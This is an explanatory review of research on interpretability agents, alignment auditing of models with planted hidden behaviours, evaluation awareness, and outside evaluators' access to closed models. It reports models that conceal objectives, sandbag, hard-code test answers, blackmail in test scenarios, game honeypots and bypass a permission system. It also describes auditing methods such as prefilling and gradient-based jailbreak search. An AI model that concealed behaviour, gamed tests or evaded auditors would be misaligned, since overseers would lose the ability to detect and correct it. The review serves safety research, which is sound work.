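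| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random on every task, but on average they were never better than the published ones. This test measures only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe them wrongly.

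### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorisation is to test agents on models whose mechanisms are known by design. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow specific programs. One computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The agent has to assign each component one of five roles, describe what that component does, and work out the model's overall task.

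Their own agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. It can use ready-made functions or write its own Python code. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model running HyVE | Correct roles | Description score | Correct tasks | Code runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 |
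| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 |

Always choosing the most common role would get 44 per cent of the roles right, so the results in the first column are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests in a sample graded by people, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Common errors across the models included arrays of the wrong shape, misused TransformerLens functions, and positions off by one because of the start-of-text token.

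Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. With the same Claude model, Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 cases it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model under study. A correct description of the task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has investigated the circuit.

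The researchers then tried HyVE on ten components that help Llama-3-8B add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini, which had the highest description score on the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a suggestive logit-lens result as proof of a causal role. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models, but Gemini's poor result suggests that scores on small artificial circuits may not predict performance on real ones.

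Library developers have started writing instructions for agents, which might prevent some of the coding errors. NDIF publishes installable NNsight "skills" for Claude Code and Codex that cover the logit lens, activation patching, steering and other methods. It also provides a general guide that users can add to an agent's context.

TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md* is meant for agents that contribute code to the library, not those that run experiments with it. Some of its rules would suit experiments too, such as not inventing test results and not dismissing a numerical difference as rounding error without evidence.

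### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), the most recent benchmark, tested ten agents on 20 concepts in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Given a concept, such as Portuguese text or cats, the agent must find the best matching feature in a large sparse autoencoder. It writes up to 64 texts at a time, and a fixed tool returns either the most active features or the activations of features the agent chooses to compare. The agent can repeat this as many times as it likes before submitting one feature.

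The benchmark compares that feature with one selected by experts, using three scores. The first depends on how highly the feature ranks among all 131,072 when the model reads relevant texts. If $r$ is the average rank of the agent's feature and $r_{\text{expert}}$ that of the experts', then

$$\text{rank score} = 100 \times \frac{2r_{\text{expert}}}{r + r_{\text{expert}}}$$

An agent scores 50 if its feature ranks ninth and the experts' feature ranks third. The activation score measures how well the feature separates relevant texts from similar but irrelevant ones, such as an English passage about Portuguese. For the steering score, a language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the output. The benchmark subtracts the rating without steering or the rating with a random vector, whichever is higher, and converts the difference to a percentage of the 4-point maximum.

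| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The table includes the highest and lowest overall scores among the agents. The gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 is smaller than the variation between Kimi's runs, so it doesn't show which agent is better.

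The agents often designed good tests. When looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which produced an activation of 44.00, and correctly rejected the feature because it detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal.

Interpreting the results was harder. In one search for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, dismissed an activation of 70.25 as negligible, even though it came from a medical history that contained no symptoms. Testing more texts didn't reliably help, since Kimi K3 got the highest overall score with fewer test texts than most of the other agents.

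The low steering scores may partly reflect the agents' weakness at finding features that affect the output, as the paper suggests. But the tool reported only activations, so the agents couldn't try steering with a feature before submitting it, while some of the experts' features came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets. A notebook, or one additional fixed tool, would have let the agents test steering effects themselves.

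## Does access to internals help researchers find unsafe behaviour?

Interpretability experiments matter for safety only if they reveal problems that ordinary questioning of the model would miss. To test whether they do, researchers need a model with a known problem, so most studies plant one and count how often auditors find it.

In March 2025 Anthropic held a contest called an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later replica of the model. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

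The game showed that auditors can uncover an objective a model has learned to hide, but it is weak evidence for any particular tool. Only four teams played, and a team's skill may matter as much as its software. A team also cannot replay the game with different tools once it knows the answer.

One technique from the game needs no access to activations. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so Anthropic's researchers had it write the user's next message instead, hoping that message would reveal the secret. Both benchmarks described below include this technique.

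Auditors did worse in a later game about sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried black-box methods, methods that use the model's internals, and further training, but could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, even though it knew what kind of problem to look for.

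### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared individual methods on a narrower task. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word.
- The user-gender model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing this.
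- The side-constraint model follows an instruction such as "reply in Polish", which arrives in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. It won't reveal what the instruction was.

The auditor was a small language model that had to guess the secret. In the baseline, it saw one prompt and the response. In the white-box versions, it also saw the output of a logit lens or a sparse autoencoder applied to the audited model's middle layers.

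An autoencoder can return hundreds of active features, many of which appear on almost any text. The researchers therefore ranked them with

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is its density. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 5 and is active on 20 per cent of tokens. Using natural logarithms, its score is 8.0. A rarer feature, with an activation of 2 and a density of 0.1 per cent, scores 13.8 and ranks higher.

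On ordinary prompts, both the logit lens and the autoencoder helped the auditor in most settings. The same kinds of readout from the original model, which didn't have the secret, generally didn't help and sometimes made the auditor's guesses worse, so the useful information came from the secret. The original model's readouts did help with the side-constraint model, because the original Llama model can already decode some Base64. Lists of tokens worked better than written descriptions of features, which makes sense when the secret is a single word.

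The researchers then used prompts that pressed the model to reveal its secret, and compared the white-box tools with stronger black-box methods. One was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and the user-message trick both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the user-gender and side-constraint models. White-box methods again improved on the baseline on these models, but by less. Nearly every method failed on the Taboo model, although prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

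Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the weaker white-box results. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations don't contain the secret for a tool to detect. An auditor may therefore learn more from activations recorded while the model is using the information than while it is refusing.

Auditors with white-box tools did better than an auditor that could only read one exchange, but no better than one that could prompt the model cleverly. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have uncovered the secrets through a longer conversation.

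### Giving the tools to an agent

The auditor in that study received each tool's output automatically. AuditBench's task is harder because an agent also has to decide when to use a tool, interpret the output and follow up on it.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, two models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit the behaviour. One model in each pair learned from examples of evasive answers alone, and the other also learned from examples of admissions to avoid.

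The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and set that model's system prompt, and most configurations gave it one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model, or 896 times per configuration.

| What the agent had | Success (per cent) |
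|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Chat and scaffolded user-message sampling | 53.2 |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Chat and one of these techniques without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9 |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3 |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. "Scaffolded" means a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the agent. The three techniques did not help the agent when it had to write its own prompts, so the gains came from the scaffolding.

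The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Source of the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Change in success, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
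| Documents | Evasive answers and admissions | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Evasive answers and admissions | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the overall average weights the rows equally. That average is close to zero, partly because honesty steering lowers it. The other four tools average about 3 points above chat alone, compared with 16 to 22.5 points for the scaffolded black-box tools. The developers had tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all from the top two rows, which may partly explain why the gains didn't carry over to the others.

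Access to internals did help with some behaviours, though the averages don't show it. One such behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On the version in the top row, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. With activation oracles, the agent found it in 14 runs, but it found it in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and also in 15 with scaffolded text completion.

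Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write user messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a hypothesis to test.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between how well a tool performs in isolation and how much it helps an investigator. The gap arises partly because agents do not use the tools they have. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it.

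A tool can also distract agents from better methods. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't engage in, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Petri's transcripts had a similar effect. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the transcripts.

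Even accurate evidence may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature was closely related to the cheating, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for hard-coded answers.

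A stronger agent might do better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. The scaffolding result also suggests that white-box tools might work better if their output were easier for the agent to use. The raw output of the autoencoders and activation oracles was too long and noisy for the agent, and the developers had already added several stages of filtering.

Anthropic has also used auditing agents on its own models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, and Anthropic used it in the alignment assessment of Claude 4. Another agent, which combined chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, investigated the model from the original auditing game and succeeded 13 per cent of the time, according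 to an unofficial summary of the work. An agent can therefore find many planted behaviours through conversation alone, but the two agents had different targets, so comparing their success rates doesn't establish that conversation works better.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that had arisen naturally. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

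In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the arguments `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the mistakes.

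These experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Renaming the arguments, for example, changed the rate by 83 points, so the correct answer for that edit is yes.

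Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of them did better than a predictor that saw only the conversation. This held for both target models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers replaced Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not improve the results. A weak agent is therefore a less convincing explanation here than it was for AuditBench.

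The predictor did take the tools' output into account. For the `randomNum` question, the natural language autoencoder's output described the model as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In other cases, the output omitted the relevant fact or pointed to the wrong one. Overall, the gains and losses cancelled out.

The tools also tended to repeat what the predictor could already see. Their output almost always mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

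This is a serious negative result for tools that read activations, because it held up under many attempts to overturn it. It doesn't cover tools that change activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The task also suits behavioural methods, since anyone with access to the model can try the edited prompt, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only $1 to $2.

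The result matters because the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models often cite evidence from the same kinds of tool. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, discusses one card's claim that a model saw its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. The post recommends treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

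### When a model recognises the test

Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the study, thinks less of the tools because of the result, but doesn't think it tested the strongest case for them. Marks expects internals to help most where behavioural experiments are hard to run. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm because it has recognised a safety test, but not mention this. Researchers could in principle make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but it is difficult to build a convincing scenario in which a model could, say, kill someone.

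In March 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that GLM-5, a large open model, showed signs of gaming alignment honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. They also found that Kimi K2.5, another large open model, often recognised such tests. They didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models, so a researcher who could only run small ones would have missed it.

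A model can recognise a test without gaming it. In a scenario that gave Kimi K2.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about a quarter of runs, but it resorted to blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others. Recognising the test may have made no difference, or the model may have recognised it every time and only sometimes written that down, which would make the comparison useless. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the written reasoning.

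*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports that most of the open models it covers almost never mentioned being tested in similar scenarios, so their text offered little evidence of awareness. The researchers used probes and steering to look for unexpressed awareness. They also found that removing instructions about metacognition (reflecting on one's own thinking) from the system prompt eliminated the awareness even in capable models, so part of the remedy may not require access to internals.

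In Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, internal measurements changed a safety conclusion. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more likely to recognise evaluations over the later stages of training, and autoencoder features related to evaluations became active more often. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from these features, it less often mentioned being tested.

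Steering also raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 per cent to between 1 and 9 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. If those figures are right, the model's perfect score depended partly on its recognising the tests, and researchers who read only the conversations would have thought it better behaved than it was.

But steering can change behaviour for other reasons. Bloom, who leads the UK institute's work on model transparency, repeated the method with colleagues on GLM-5 in April 2026. They computed vectors from pairs of contrasting sentences, one describing a test and the other a real deployment. They also made control vectors from pairs unrelated to testing. gentic.news reports that the control vectors could change the rate of blackmail as much as the test-related ones.

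Suppose that steering a model to stop it recognising tests raises misbehaviour from 0 to 8 per cent, and that steering with an unrelated vector of the same length raises it to 7 per cent (these numbers are invented). Only one percentage point of the increase can then be attributed to the model no longer recognising the test, and even that may be noise. The Sonnet 4.5 figures need the same comparison before anyone can say how much of the rise had this cause.

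### Are planted problems easier to find?

Steering against test recognition looks more reliable on a model with a planted behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made it write code as though it were deployed. The researchers could check this because they knew how the deployed model was supposed to behave, but nobody has an equivalent check for GLM-5 or Claude.

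Planting a behaviour can also leave traces that make a tool look better than it is. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and user-gender models only on conversations related to the secret. The activations became biased towards the secret in general, and white-box methods worked unrealistically well on the Taboo model. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, and the results described above come from these corrected models.

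AuditBench's models may have a similar weakness. AuditBench cites Minder and others, who found that training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that develops over many stages of ordinary training may be more widely spread and harder to read.

In other respects, planted behaviours are harder to find. AuditBench's models were specifically trained not to admit what they did, whereas Gemma did not hide its mistake about `randomNum`. A natural behaviour may be obvious from the conversation, in which case a white-box tool may add little. Difficulty also varies among planted behaviours. With every tool included, AuditBench's agent averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

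It is unclear why tools that helped in some auditing games failed in CHIVE, because CHIVE differed from the games in two ways. Its behaviours were natural instead of planted, and its task was different. An auditor in a game has to work out what a model does, and a list of active features may suggest something to look for. CHIVE's predictor already knew what the model had done and had to work out why. Testing both tasks on both kinds of behaviour could separate the effects of these two differences.

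### What should a tool have to beat?

Whether a tool appears useful can depend on the baseline. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder had 8 successes, compared with 1 for plain chat and 15 for scaffolded prefilling. Plain chat is a reasonable baseline for someone who has no time to build anything better. But to decide whether an audit needs white-box access, it is better to compare the tool with the best black-box method that the same effort could produce.

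Effort is hard to equalise across methods. AuditBench limited how much text its agent wrote but not how much its tools returned, so a scaffolded tool could return many sampled answers without using any of the agent's budget. The label "black-box" is also imprecise for some of these methods, because prefilling and text completion don't require activations but do require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window offers.

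False alarms also matter, because in a real audit each one takes time to investigate and may delay the release of a harmless model. An AuditBench agent could make nine wrong accusations and still succeed with the tenth, and every model it examined had something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, though, so the test was easier than AuditBench in that respect.

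Most case studies in system cards have no baseline. They report what a tool found in a suspicious conversation, but not what a careful reader would have concluded from the conversation alone. The CHIVE team suggests that future reports mark which evidence was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool. An auditor could do this by having someone write an explanation before looking at the activations.

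## Who can use such tools on closed models?

The strongest language models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Outside researchers can read or change activations only if the developer runs their experiment, lets them work inside the company or gives them a copy of the model. The main obstacle is access rather than a lack of tools, since Anthropic's researchers were already using Garçon on the company's own models in 2021.

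### Four ways to let outsiders in

Under structured access, a developer keeps control of a model but lets approved people do specified things with it. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined what outside researchers need for different kinds of study and recommended that developers offer a research API with more options than customers get.

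Such an API could return selected activations. A researcher could send 1,000 true and false statements, ask for the last token's vector at one layer, and train a probe on a laptop. With a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, the vectors would take only 16 MB at two bytes per number. Patching and steering would need an API that also accepts vectors to add to the stream. Either way, the researcher could work only at the places in the model that the developer exposed.

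Goodfire's Ember, launched in December 2024, was a service of this kind for open models. Users could see which features were active on a prompt and make them stronger or weaker without running the model themselves. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) described Ember as the company's flagship platform, but Goodfire later closed it to the public. Ember's users could still study the same models on NDIF or their own GPUs. If the developer of a closed model withdrew a similar API, researchers would have no other way to study that model's internals.

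Researchers could study a closed model by sending whole experiments to its developer's servers, much as NDIF's users send theirs to NDIF. This would allow patching, ablation and computing gradients, though the developer would still decide which operations to permit.

A third option is to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop during training and speak directly to staff. If their agreement covers the company's internal tools, they could run any experiment those tools support.

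The developer could also put a copy of the weights in a secure facility that someone else runs. Researchers there could add hooks anywhere and train the model further, without the developer seeing their tests in advance. But a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill twenty-five 80 GB GPUs, and running the model would take more memory. The facility would also need the developer's own code for running the model, or a rewritten version that might not match it.

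### The case for more than a chat window

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only a model's outputs can miss serious failures and learn little about their causes. With white-box access, auditors can also use gradients, inspect activations and fine-tune the model.

Access to gradients can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor wants to find a 20-token ending that makes a model answer a harmful request, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Testing every possible single-token replacement takes a million queries for just one round of changes. A single backward pass gives rough estimates of the effects of all million replacements, which makes the search practical because the auditor can test only the most promising few.

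Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show in ordinary tests. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor who knows what a model was trained on has a better idea of what to test.

The mixed results of activation-reading tools in the previous section weaken one part of this argument for access, but not the parts about gradients and fine-tuning.

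Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators have often received only the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before release. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can assess. Apollo is also concerned that models may recognise evaluations, as the previous section discussed.

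### What can a technical design protect?

Developers worry about theft of the weights. Keeping the file on their own servers isn't enough, because activations can give weights away. If a researcher can read the vectors that enter and leave a matrix $W$, and puts them side by side as the columns of $X$ and $Y$, then

$$Y = WX \quad\text{so}\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

Suppose the input $(1, 0)$ produces $(2, 6)$ and the input $(1, 1)$ produces $(3, 8)$. Subtracting shows that $(0, 1)$ would produce $(1, 2)$, which gives the whole matrix:

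$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Recovering a matrix with 8,192 columns takes 8,192 independent inputs and their outputs, which one long prompt could supply. Rounding would make the result approximate, but more data would improve it. An API can make this much harder by never exposing both the inputs and the outputs of the same matrix.

A more general defence is to limit how much data leaves the server. At one gigabyte a day, copying a trillion weights would take about five and a half years at two bytes per weight, or 500 days if the thief reduced them to four bits each. The same limit would let a researcher download the last token's vectors from all 80 layers for about 760 prompts a day. Larger jobs, such as training a sparse autoencoder, would have to run on the server. The limit protects the weights but doesn't stop someone from using the model's answers to train an imitation,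 which any paying customer could try to do.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because many of them can be stated in a few words or numbers. The length of a residual stream vector gives the model's width, and the number of layers gives its depth. A useful training method may fit in a paragraph. A server could hide the width and depth by returning only a probe's score, but a researcher who sees only scores can't explore the model. To protect such small secrets, developers have to rely mainly on contracts and on choosing whom to trust.

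Steering can weaken a model's refusals, so these tools could be misused. A server could limit this risk by logging every experiment and withholding the generated text, but evaluators who test for dangerous abilities need to read that text. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave cybersecurity and biosecurity testers models without some of the usual safeguards, under security controls. Developers can therefore manage the risk for a few approved groups, but this doesn't help them open the same access to everyone.

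Better software can reduce the computing cost by running probed and ordinary requests together in an inference engine, but it can't remove the cost of experts and the employees who work with them. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

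The reported terms neither guarantee nor rule out access to activations. Anthropic's own auditors have used natural language autoencoders and other white-box tools, so access equivalent to theirs might well include activations. But sharing unprocessed activations is hard to reconcile with the ban on sharing architectural details, because their shape reveals part of the architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

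Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says it limits redactions to narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need approval to publish.

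### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Only Goodfire has a published role that clearly includes working with activations. Its interpretability researchers will work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse models' internals during training.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026), Goodfire's access to OpenAI's models includes internal signals from the training process, and Goodfire will look for problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. The work also includes debugging, which usually requires changing a model's internals as well as reading them, so Goodfire may be able to patch and steer the models too.

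The other three groups will mainly study behaviour and records. OpenAI lists "model checkpoints" among the resources that assessors may receive. For Apollo, this means sending queries to intermediate versions of a model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR may sample text from checkpoints. Querying a checkpoint shows how behaviour changed during training, but a researcher can't patch a model by sending it prompts.

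| Arrangement | Described access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and records; architecture excluded; activations not specified | No veto; Anthropic may require redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, data, written reasoning, rewards, queries to checkpoints | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
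| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoint samples, training and test transcripts, monitoring records from one large run | METR publishes independently; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, raw written reasoning, evaluations, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The missing activations could matter for one of the four claims Apollo will assess, which is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developer. Reading a model's written reasoning can show whether a monitor catches suspicious passages, but not how often the model decides to subvert its developer without writing anything down. An activation probe might help in that case.

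*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, gets access to OpenAI's models. From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI. They may use some of their own tools and can request more access. OpenAI may refuse these requests, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what it received. Transluce accepts no payment for the work.

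OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Critics also object that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo may have substantive conversations only with pre-approved employees unless it involves OpenAI, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

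Goodfire has the deepest access to internals but a weaker claim to be an independent auditor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), writes that its arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire preferred to stay independent and sell its technology to several developers. That plan would give Goodfire a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developers it examines. Its findings may still be very useful to OpenAI, but the public would have less reason to treat them as an outside check.

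### Who decides what the public can read?

Outside evaluators' publication rights have improved in the past year. Contract excerpts from November 2025 required OpenAI's written approval before publication and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under the new terms, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can redact it and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version.

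Apollo may publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence behind them. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication, since its principles for them include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify when a finding would affect whether people think a model should be released, because the release decision may come before publication.

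In October 2026, METR published a short review of part of an Anthropic risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR worked under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or remove anything in it, but Anthropic made no redactions, according to the review. The reviewers had seen only the risk report itself, so they had little confidential information to reveal.

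With much deeper access, METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement.

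An interpretability report could lose even more to redaction. To check a claim that a probe detects deception, readers would want to know the layer it reads, its training examples and its error rate, and ideally they would run it themselves. A developer could approve publishing the error rate but redact the layer on the grounds that it reveals the model's architecture.
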